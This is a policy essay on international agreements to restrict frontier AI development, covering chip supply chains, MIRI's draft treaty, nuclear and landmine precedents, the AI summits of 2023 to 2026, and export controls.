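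The group of states an agreement needs is small today and likely to grow. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Catching up could take longer because, according to Gan, a follower advances partly by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap narrows. But if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, a state with a hundredth of the leaders' compute could match today's models in a little over four years.

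### Developers, chip suppliers and hosts

| States | What a halt needs from them | What happens if one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | An end to their own largest training runs | The other has little reason to stop |
| Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Control over who receives chips, memory and chipmaking equipment | Holdouts may be able to buy what they lack |
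| Countries with large data centres | Access for inspectors and control over the power supply | Developers can move their training there |

Making an advanced chip requires every link in the supply chain, so one government can sometimes cut off a state outside the agreement without help. The Netherlands could deny it new extreme-ultraviolet machines, because the Dutch company ASML has no competitor. Denying it high-bandwidth memory would require both South Korea, home to SK Hynix and Samsung, and the United States, home to Micron. Japanese companies dominate the supply of the light-sensitive chemicals that chip factories use. A coalition can therefore deny chips to a holdout much more easily than it can get every capable state to restrain itself.

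This leverage applies to new chips, so it doesn't affect the roughly 20 million frontier chips already in use until they wear out or become obsolete. It is also weak against the United States, whose companies design most AI chips. Taiwan depends on American support to deter a Chinese attack, and would take an enormous risk by withholding chips to force the United States into a treaty. So far the pressure has come from the United States. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment after the United States urged them to limit China's access.

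Forethought discusses a bargain in which the suppliers keep sending chips to the United States in return for access to its frontier models. They would still worry that an American government with superintelligence might no longer need them. The suggested safeguard is a set of kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. It is hard to imagine any American president agreeing to that, but it addresses a real weakness in the bargain. Suppliers have most leverage before the AI exists, and they need the promise to hold afterwards.

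A treaty needs the countries that host data centres mainly because a member could otherwise secretly move forbidden work to a country outside the agreement. Hosts control land, permits and electricity. Chatham House includes location, energy and market access among the assets that middle powers (states with some weight but far less AI capability than the United States or China) can use to attract investment. A host such as the United Arab Emirates could make access for inspectors a condition of building there, but an exporter that disliked the condition could send its next shipment of chips to another host.

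### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered

The United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons away from other countries, including their own allies. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts of a treaty in Geneva. The final text came into force in 1970, after the two countries, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty set openly unequal duties. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons, while all other members had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection. In return, the treaty promised those other members access to peaceful nuclear technology and committed all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

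For some governments, protection by an ally probably mattered more than either promise. West Germany and Japan could do without nuclear weapons partly because the United States had agreed to defend them. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it doubted that the United States would protect it. It ratified the treaty in 1975 and soon afterwards, under American pressure, cancelled the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium.

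Supplier controls came later. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common conditions for sales.

Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty grew slowly, and France and China joined only in 1992. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but nine have them today. The treaty is part of the reason, though alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also held governments back. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

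All four of these holdouts have nuclear weapons, but the restraint of about 180 other countries is still valuable. An AI agreement with the same record would fail if one dangerous project were enough for catastrophe. MIRI wants adherence "at least equal" to that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but by MIRI's own account of the danger, merely matching the treaty would be far too little, so its plan has to stop holdouts as well as recruit members.

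Inducements would also be harder to design for an AI agreement than for a nuclear one. Reactor fuel usually needs further processing before it can go into a bomb, so exporters could share the fuel and withhold the means of processing it. But the same chips that run a hospital's AI model can contribute to a forbidden training run. A coalition could offer supervised use of its data centres, but a government that values independence may see this as a poor substitute for its own chips.

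### MIRI's coalition and its plan for holdouts

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China as the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' influence to attract nearly all other states, starting with those that hold many chips or control the supply chain.

MIRI's plan for holdouts combines offers and threats. Members would get access to the coalition's data centres for approved uses, and poorer countries would receive technical help and pay less towards monitoring. Holdouts would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and members would refuse to import their AI services. Sanctions and visa bans could follow.

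The plan is also meant to stop people from taking their knowledge abroad. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. A researcher who moved to a holdout to continue such research would risk arrest. The coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire.

If a country still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases it could destroy the project's models and equipment.

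These threats are not equally believable. A ban on foreign AI services would protect members' companies from rivals that cut corners on safety, giving members a commercial reason to impose it, as in the Montreal case. Refusing to sell chips would cost manufacturers revenue but would directly reduce the danger to members. An attack on a data centre could start a war. Seven states other than the United States and China have nuclear weapons, and the coalition would have to be willing to threaten any of them that refused to join.

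MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as precedents. Much of the world imposed severe sanctions on North Korea, but it kept its weapons. MIRI states that Iran is trying to develop nuclear weapons, which Iran denies. Iran's opponents have repeatedly sabotaged and bombed its nuclear programme, and inspectors now cannot account for its most highly enriched uranium. These measures may have caused delays, but they did not resolve either case.

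Chip controls could work better than nuclear sanctions did, because North Korea made its plutonium in its own small reactor, while no country outside the present supply chain could soon make leading AI chips. With today's methods, a holdout with 1,000 chips would need about 25 years to match the 90-day run on 100,000 chips calculated earlier. But if methods improved threefold each year, a run that started three years from now would need about 11 months. MIRI accepts that such progress could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, though it thinks a country with few chips would need many years to achieve this alone. A training run on those 1,000 chips would also exceed the draft's limit in about a month, so the coalition would have to deal with chips that holdouts already own as well as block new ones.

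States that join an agreement may later leave it, as North Korea did when it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear equipment. MIRI's draft requires a state that leaves to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. A government that leaves because it wants to race ahead in AI would have strong reason to refuse, and the rest of the coalition could not compel the United States or China to comply. The plan for holdouts works against weaker states, but it depends on both the United States and China staying in the agreement.

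MIRI points out that members must monitor even harmless states outside the agreement, and that this burden is heaviest at the start, when there are few members and many outsiders. It expects the United States and China to do most of this early work, which is reasonable given their existing intelligence services. Scher and colleagues also admit that the United States would give up its technological lead, which American leaders have said they want to keep.

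### Tying market access to safety

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a coalition that would not have to wait for the United States or China. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union to make access to their combined markets conditional on meeting safety requirements. Companies would have to test frontier models before deployment and submit to independent audits. The governments would share testing facilities, jointly fund safety research and set up a common system for reporting incidents.

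Regulators already impose conditions of this kind on medicines and aircraft. Regulators who apply them to AI don't need to search for hidden data centres, because the company comes to them and has to supply the evidence. A larger combined market also gives companies less reason to build a special version for each country.

The proposal depends on companies losing more by giving up the coalition's market than by complying. Suppose that the coalition provides 30 per cent of a developer's revenue and compliance costs 2 per cent, so the developer should comply. But if computing capacity is scarce, the developer could sell most of what those customers would have used to someone else. If this replaced 95 per cent of the lost sales, staying out would cost only 1.5 per cent of revenue, and the developer would prefer that to complying.

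Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes pressures that make this worry realistic. American developers fear that foreign customers will copy or misuse their models, and they may lack the capacity to serve everyone. When Anthropic announced the limited release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, the initial list of users included no company or government outside the United States.

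The analyst Anton Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers cannot build frontier AI and that a country with weaker AI than its adversaries accepts an intolerable security deficit. If he is right, a government that shut out the best models would hurt itself first. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he advises safety advocates in these countries to stop seeking leverage and work on making deployment go well at home. An adviser at a meeting in Ottawa said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause now, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The adviser concluded, however, that Canada needs a coalition.

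Leicht is persuasive about a pause, but less so about testing. Companies can comply with a testing rule at modest cost and keep their customers, so governments can demand it without being ready to live without frontier AI. But governments would have to act together, which raises the free-rider problem again. A country that admitted a new model three months before its partners would give its own companies a head start and still benefit from the partners' test results. European Union members are better placed to act together than the wider group because they already share one market and one AI law.

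Even if it worked perfectly, a market rule would reach only the models that companies offer for sale. A developer could train a dangerous model, use it internally and never apply for approval. The rule would also do little about weights that anyone can download. It suits the product risks for which a partial coalition is useful, but it cannot by itself prevent a developer from building superintelligence. It could still help with a later halt, because MIRI's proposed ban on outsiders' AI services would need the same large markets and a legal procedure for excluding a model.

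### Who gets a say

The most obvious objection to MIRI's plan is that a council of two countries would decide what every other country may build. Negotiating with every country would not easily solve this. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, called agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible". An agreement they all accepted might also require very little. Barrett explains that free-riding can continue even when every state takes part, because states may agree by consensus on obligations too weak to need enforcing.

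Scher and colleagues' draft is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because the United States and China would obey the same training limits as everyone else. But they would also start with most of the chips, the best existing models and control of the council. Countries that remember how little the nuclear powers did about disarmament would want more than a promise that this advantage is temporary.

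In his work on sanctions, Barrett thinks it is fair to punish a free-rider, but not a country that has no interest in solving the problem, and that compensation can make the threat of sanctions fair. Under the Montreal Protocol, richer members paid developing countries' compliance costs. A poor country with no AI industry could reasonably expect the same before it agreed to track chip sales, admit inspectors and turn away foreign researchers. If it saw the rules as protection for American and Chinese companies, it might sign the agreement but enforce it badly, which would let a developer break the rules there undetected.

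The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a possible compromise. Its 41-member council can act quickly on an inspection, while the conference of all members decides on the most serious measures. An AI agreement could leave urgent decisions to a small council and require a vote of all members to change the permanent limits. The United States and China would probably insist on a veto over those changes, so the other members could block a new rule but not impose one.

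## How states have lined up in AI talks, 2023 to 2026

Governments have discussed AI in both large and small groups, and the membership has changed from meeting to meeting. No strict commitment has yet included both the United States and China.

| Forum | Participants | Notable absentees | Commitment | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Russia | Acknowledge the risks of frontier AI and study them together | None |
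| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | China | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks | None |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 signatories | United States, Britain | Promote open, inclusive and sustainable AI | None |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | More than 80 states | Neither leading AI power | Cooperate voluntarily, mainly on access to AI | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, set up in 2025 | Open to all UN members | The United States voted against the panel's membership | Assess evidence and exchange views | None |
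| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed by China in 2025 | Open to all, according to China | Not settled in the proposal | Share technology and align rules | None proposed |
| Norway-Finland statement, September 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission at launch | United States, China, Britain, France | Call for mandatory testing and explore a new institution | None yet, though the text proposes verification |
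| Paris call, November 2026 | Six governments and several AI companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | Allow some outside testing and give early warnings | Some independent tests, no announced sanctions |
| Autonomous-weapons conference, November 2026 | 128 treaty members | No major military power | Draft an instrument by 2028 | None |

### Four summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both signed the declaration. Computer Weekly reported that the signatories saw "substantial risks" in deliberate misuse of AI and in unintended problems of control. They also mentioned privacy, bias, fairness and many other issues, so almost any government could find its own concern in the text.

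Six months later, nearly the same group met in Seoul. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that ministers this time described a particular danger, agreeing that a frontier model could pose severe risks by helping non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. They did not say how much help would be too much. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* found that the statement lacked specificity, and the statement's criteria for assessing a model were only things governments "may" consider.

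The Paris summit gave less attention to catastrophe. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists narrowing digital divides and avoiding market concentration among the summit's priorities. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* counted 58 countries that signed, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. China and India are both on the list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The United States, where Donald Trump had taken office three weeks earlier, refused to sign, and Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation.

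The United States did sign the declaration in New Delhi a year later, along with China and more than 80 other countries. But Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. The United States could do both because the declaration was voluntary and required nothing of American companies.

Smaller governments also used the summit to meet each other. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) came out of a meeting between the two countries' AI ministers in New Delhi on 19 February. Seven months later, both countries signed the call for control of frontier AI that Norway and Finland led.

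### The UN bodies and China's alternative

The United Nations had been discussing AI for a decade before Bletchley. Renata Dwan, who studies international security at the UN Foundation, said on the podcast *Global Dispatches* that the debate began in 2013, when a UN human rights expert raised the problem of autonomous weapons. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, issued ethical principles in 2021, and UN members agreed on a Global Digital Compact in 2024.

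In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess research on AI's benefits and dangers. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern AI, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a data centre or require a company to hand over information. The United States still objected, and in February 2026 it and Paraguay cast the only votes against the panel's proposed members, with 117 countries in favour.

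The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged frontier AI laboratories to engage with it. The panel has to rely on companies for much of its evidence, whereas the seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban could run their own trial network.

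In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang used a speech in Shanghai to propose a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China suggested basing in the city. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The proposal appeals to governments that fear being shut out of the technology, though hosting the organisation would also give China influence over its agenda. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published an AI plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, so it is unlikely to see the new organisation as neutral.

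### Who signed the Norway-Finland statement

Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, launched their statement on 21 September 2026, during the annual UN leaders' gathering. News reports gave different numbers of signatories, but readers can determine the correct number from the statement's text.

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 20 countries. A Romanian report, DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman*, counted each name as a separate state. Stanciuc (2026),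 in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, probably by counting Finland twice.

The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* reports that nine more countries joined shortly after the launch, which would bring the total to 29. *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul, mentions leaders from 31 countries at an online follow-up meeting in October, but a government could attend without having signed.

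The statement makes three requests:

- Companies should test frontier models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

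The third request is closer to a verified agreement than anything the four summits produced. But the leaders asked other governments only to "explore" the institution, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that they did not specify the thresholds. They also did not ask anyone to slow down or pause, according to *AI*, a Greek report from enikos.gr.

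At the October meeting, the leaders discussed starting with something smaller, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot programme for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses, as airlines do. Experts from interested countries will also study possible international mechanisms. These governments can begin without American or Chinese permission, but most of the incidents worth reporting are likely to occur at companies in those two countries.

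The French president, Emmanuel Macron, approached some of those companies directly. On 9 November his office announced the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and six governments. All the governments except France had signed the September statement. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when they go wrong. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven companies and found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. The six governments have not said what a company would face for breaking its promises, beyond embarrassment.

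### Why Britain's position kept changing

Britain's record is hard to explain as a single strategy, partly because three prime ministers made the decisions. Rishi Sunak organised the Bletchley summit and wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. He invited China despite objections from some in his Conservative Party, because he thought a serious discussion of frontier AI had to include every leading AI power.

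His Labour successor, Keir Starmer, declined to sign in Paris. Tech Monitor reported that the government was concerned about national security and a lack of clarity on global governance, and British officials complained that the text did too little to address either. The United States also did not sign, but Vance was worried about too much regulation. Critics still suspected Britain of following Washington. That same week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its stated concern about national security.

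Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026. Britain was missing from the Norway-Finland statement that September, although the text covered independent testing, which Britain's own institute does. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called Britain "noticeably absent" but noted that Burnham had promised at the UN to lead work on a global agreement. One plausible guess is that he wanted to keep his options open for Britain's own plan. Støre hoped that Britain would take up the subject as chair of the G20, the group of large economies. Burnham joined Macron's online meeting in November, but Britain was not among the six governments that BetaKit listed.

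By early December, Britain was planning an AI "pact" for the G20 leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. Burnham had given a parliamentary committee four principles at the end of November, according to enikos.gr, citing *Politico*: human control of AI, transparency about what laboratories discover, independent verification of how developers manage risk, and making the most of AI's benefits.

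People close to Burnham attribute his new interest to a series of increasingly worrying reports. He had also heard from Macron, the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney, intelligence officials and King Charles. A large cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November seems to have added urgency. One official had the impression that Burnham did not care about AI when he took office. Some thought he just needed something to announce at the hearing, which his allies deny.

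Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in Miami in mid-December. British officials intend to promote the four principles privately there but do not expect a separate session on AI. Jonathan Black, who used to prepare G20 summits for British prime ministers, expects officials to settle the outline by about March 2027 and do the detailed work that year. Burnham told the committee that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards.

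Some in the British government want to start with technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves. They would leave a formal agreement on regulation until later because they expect the United States, China or both to resist it. An official described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". That would be difficult in the G20, which normally works by consensus. Of its 19 member countries, only Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye were among the first signatories of the Norway-Finland statement. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash, but by then every member had already suffered from the crisis.

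### How one word stopped the autonomous-weapons talks

The November 2026 conference in Geneva shows how consensus works when a large majority wants a treaty. States were discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little human intervention. The talks fell under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with five protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers.

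The CCW's members had discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In September 2026, their expert group agreed on a non-binding set of elements for future rules. *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (The News International, 2026) called the agreement a breakthrough, but *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that American and Russian delegates had deleted or weakened widely supported provisions.

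Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed turning those elements into a sixth protocol. Negotiators would have met for 25 days in 2027 and produced a draft that year. The seven states left the prohibitions, and therefore any method of checking them, to the negotiations.

Support was broad, but its extent varied by forum. Around 100 nations backed the move, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The General Assembly has more members than the CCW, and a vote there did not commit any state to a date.

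The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal. Even if each member independently had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, a proposal would have about a 28 per cent chance of passing. If the CCW decided by a two-thirds vote, 86 members would be enough to pass a proposal.

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* describes how the text changed over the rest of the week.

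| When | What states would have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate by consensus an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
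| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning the majority had given up any guarantee that the result would be binding. Russia still refused, reportedly because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates heard that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If that was true, he could not have agreed that night, whatever the majority conceded on substance.

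The final mandate gives an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that critics including Human Rights Watch accused the conference of putting the problem off. The mandate does permit a treaty, but the same members would have to adopt it under the same rule.

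Accounts differ on how far the United States was responsible for this. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, attributes the collapse to Russia. The Reuters report lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding measures. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press, reports that advocates of a treaty blame both Russia and the United States. Løvold, who clearly favours a treaty, blames both countries in his headline, but he describes only Russian objections in the last hours.

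These accounts can all be true if the United States helped weaken the text during the week and Russia alone held out at the end. They don't establish whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock version. It didn't need to state a position, because Russia was already blocking that version.

### What Ottawa gained by leaving the room

Løvold concludes that states wanting a treaty on autonomous weapons must now pursue it outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s. In May 1996 a CCW conference tightened the rules on mines but could not agree to ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban.

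The organisers let in any state that supported a ban and wrote the text without waiting for the others. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for its mines in Korea, and withdrew when the other states refused. In December, 122 states signed. The process took 14 months, while the CCW has already spent 12 years on autonomous weapons.

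The treaty now has more than 160 members, which have destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. It also made mines less acceptable among non-members, and legal trade in them almost stopped. But the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas never joined. Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine since 2022, and the United States supplied some to Ukraine in 2024.

The treaty eventually lost members because of Russia's conduct as well. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave, because they wanted mines to defend their borders. Three of the five later signed the September 2026 statement on frontier AI. Those three governments evidently did not object to international limits in general, but they would not accept the ban on mines while a hostile neighbour ignored it.

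A state that bans landmines makes its own fields safer whatever Russia does. A ban on autonomous weapons would have some of the same value, since it could restrain members' armies and might discourage companies from making the weapons. It would do less to protect a member whose enemy used them. An Ottawa-style treaty limiting frontier training would miss most of that training if the United States and China stayed out.

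States that take a treaty out of a consensus forum can still win the support of some great powers. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. The United States voted in favour but never ratified the treaty. Russia and China abstained, though China joined in 2020. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could use the same route, but they do not yet have a finished text.

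### What the blocs disagree about

Governments disagree about which risks an AI agreement should cover. Dwan recalls that Western governments and civil society groups first treated AI at the UN as a human rights issue, emphasizing privacy, surveillance and bias. Many developing countries wanted to discuss how AI could speed up their development instead. During the talks on the Global Digital Compact, some of them asked whether "safety" would become a reason to deny them the technology. They had the Non-Proliferation Treaty in mind. The strictest AI proposals resemble that treaty because they would control who may obtain chips.

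Dwan now sees more agreement on the need to manage AI's risks. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed the September statement, which is an attempt to combine the two concerns by calling for mandatory testing and promising not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. No one has yet committed money or chips to that promise. A government that signed mainly to gain access will have less reason to stay if that access doesn't come.

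States divide along different lines over sovereignty. The Trump administration objects to international bodies having authority over American companies, which is why it could sign a voluntary declaration in New Delhi and vote against a purely advisory panel in the same month. China also defends national sovereignty, but presents this as protecting weaker states from technological monopolies. Even governments that want cooperation may want to keep control of the details. After Macron's meeting in November, the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that states could choose different approaches to monitoring models. If they do, inspectors would find it harder to compare results between countries.

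The UN's role is a separate dispute, which also divides the Norway-Finland initiative. Stubb told *Politico* that he would personally prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved. Støre said the G7 and the G20 were somewhat more focused. Most developing countries have no seat in either, so using these quicker forums would revive the suspicion that rich countries are writing the rules. China praises the UN's central role but suggests a new organisation in Shanghai.

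### Do more members mean weaker promises?

The summits seem to support the common view that an agreement must become weaker as more states join it. Seoul's statement had slightly fewer signatories than Bletchley's and was more specific, while the Paris and New Delhi statements had many more signatories and called for less on safety. The 20 governments in the September statement called for mandatory testing, which no summit of 60 or 80 governments had done.

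The size of a group alone cannot explain how much its members agree to limit. The Ottawa treaty began with 122 signatures and a total ban on anti-personnel mines, whereas the US-China dialogue on AI has only two members and limits nothing. The autonomous-weapons conference had 128 members, most of whom wanted a stronger text than they got. Another 20 supporters would have changed nothing, while excluding Russia would at least have removed the objection that stopped negotiations.

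It matters more whether the group includes states that would have to give up something they value, and whether those states can block the text. Ottawa's organisers left such states out, so they could not block it. Most signatories of the September statement would give up little, because they have few frontier developers to regulate. Demanding mandatory testing of another country's companies is easy, so the statement is weak evidence of what a small group of AI powers would accept.

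The causes are also hard to separate with so few cases. A host who expects the United States and China to attend may write a vague text, and cautious governments may sign only if the text is vague. The change of American president between Seoul and Paris probably changed the list of signatories more than anything the organisers wrote.

Britain will face this choice in its G20 talks. If Burnham insists on American and Chinese signatures, he will probably have to settle for technical standards that companies apply to themselves. A coalition of willing states could agree on independent verification sooner, but it would need cooperation from companies based outside its territory, and the Paris call has secured that from only some of them.

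## How governments adapt to limits and to one another

Governments and companies begin adjusting to a limit as soon as they expect it, and much of what they do is legal. Suppose that a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP from 1 January. Adaptation could take three forms:

- Early build-up: a developer finishes a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in December and keeps the model.
- Substitution: a developer keeps every run at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spends the savings on better data, or on letting the finished model compute for longer before it answers.
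- Revision: the parties see this happening and lower the limit, or extend it to something else.

Cheating, unlike early build-up or substitution, breaks the rule. A developer that secretly trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in March is cheating, and good inspectors might catch it. They would find no violation in the other two, even if the treaty ended up limiting very little. A government can respond to substitution by asking for a better rule, but if it calls substitution cheating, it may leave a treaty that it could have amended.

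### A test deadline and a freeze on launchers

In July 1974, American and Soviet leaders signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they set the limit to begin on 31 March 1976. This left plenty of time to build up first. In the meantime, the United States tested several weapons well above 150 kilotons, some in the last month before the deadline.

SALT I, signed in May 1972, is the best-known case of substitution. It froze land-based missile launchers at about 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union and capped submarine launchers, but it did not limit warheads. Engineers had already learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The United States fitted 550 silos with Minuteman III missiles, which carried three warheads each, increasing the warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650. By rough estimates, the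 United States went from 5,700 strategic warheads in 1972 to 8,500 in 1977, and the Soviet Union from 2,500 to 4,000.

SALT I may not have caused the increase. The United States first deployed multiple warheads in 1970, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. During the talks, each side proposed a ban on them on terms the other was likely to refuse. Washington wanted on-site inspection, while Moscow wanted to prohibit production but allow the tests it needed to catch up. Without the freeze, there might have been more launchers as well as more warheads on each. But SALT I does show that capping one component of a weapon will not cap the total if a substitute is ready.

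The Soviet Union also replaced some of its smaller missiles with the much larger SS-19, which carried six warheads. This is better described as substitution than as a violation, the term American critics used, because the two sides had never agreed on a definition of a "heavy" missile and Moscow had not accepted the one that Washington announced unilaterally.

Governments were slow to revise the limits. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have limited missiles with multiple warheads, but the United States never ratified it. START, signed 19 years after SALT I, was the first treaty limiting strategic warheads to enter into force.

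### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq cheated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other states adapted. IAEA inspectors had regularly confirmed that Iraq's declared nuclear material was in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium at undeclared sites. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the 1940s and many experts considered obsolete. In July 1991 the IAEA's Board found Iraq in breach of its obligations.

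The IAEA already had the right to request special inspections elsewhere, but had never used it to search an undeclared site. The Board strengthened the system in May 1997 by approving a model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must also report, for example, its uranium mines and any manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples.

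More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. Reporting under it led South Korea to disclose in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium. But adoption is voluntary. Iran applied the protocol from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during disputes with Western governments. The protocol's history shows that states can repair a weak inspection system after a scandal, but it gives less reason to expect them to do so in time. Iraq's programme came to light through a war, and the protocol took six more years.

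### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

US export controls on AI chips are the best-documented case in AI of a government setting rules and others responding to them. China never agreed to these controls, so a Chinese company that finds a legal way around them is not breaking any agreement.

| US rule | What it restricted | What companies could still use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips with both high performance and fast links to other chips | Fast chips with slower links |
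| October 2023 | Chips by total performance and performance density | Weaker chips with fast memory, and rented chips abroad |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory | Existing stocks, and rented chips abroad |
| November 2026 | Large-scale rental to Chinese companies | Smaller rentals, and Chinese chips |

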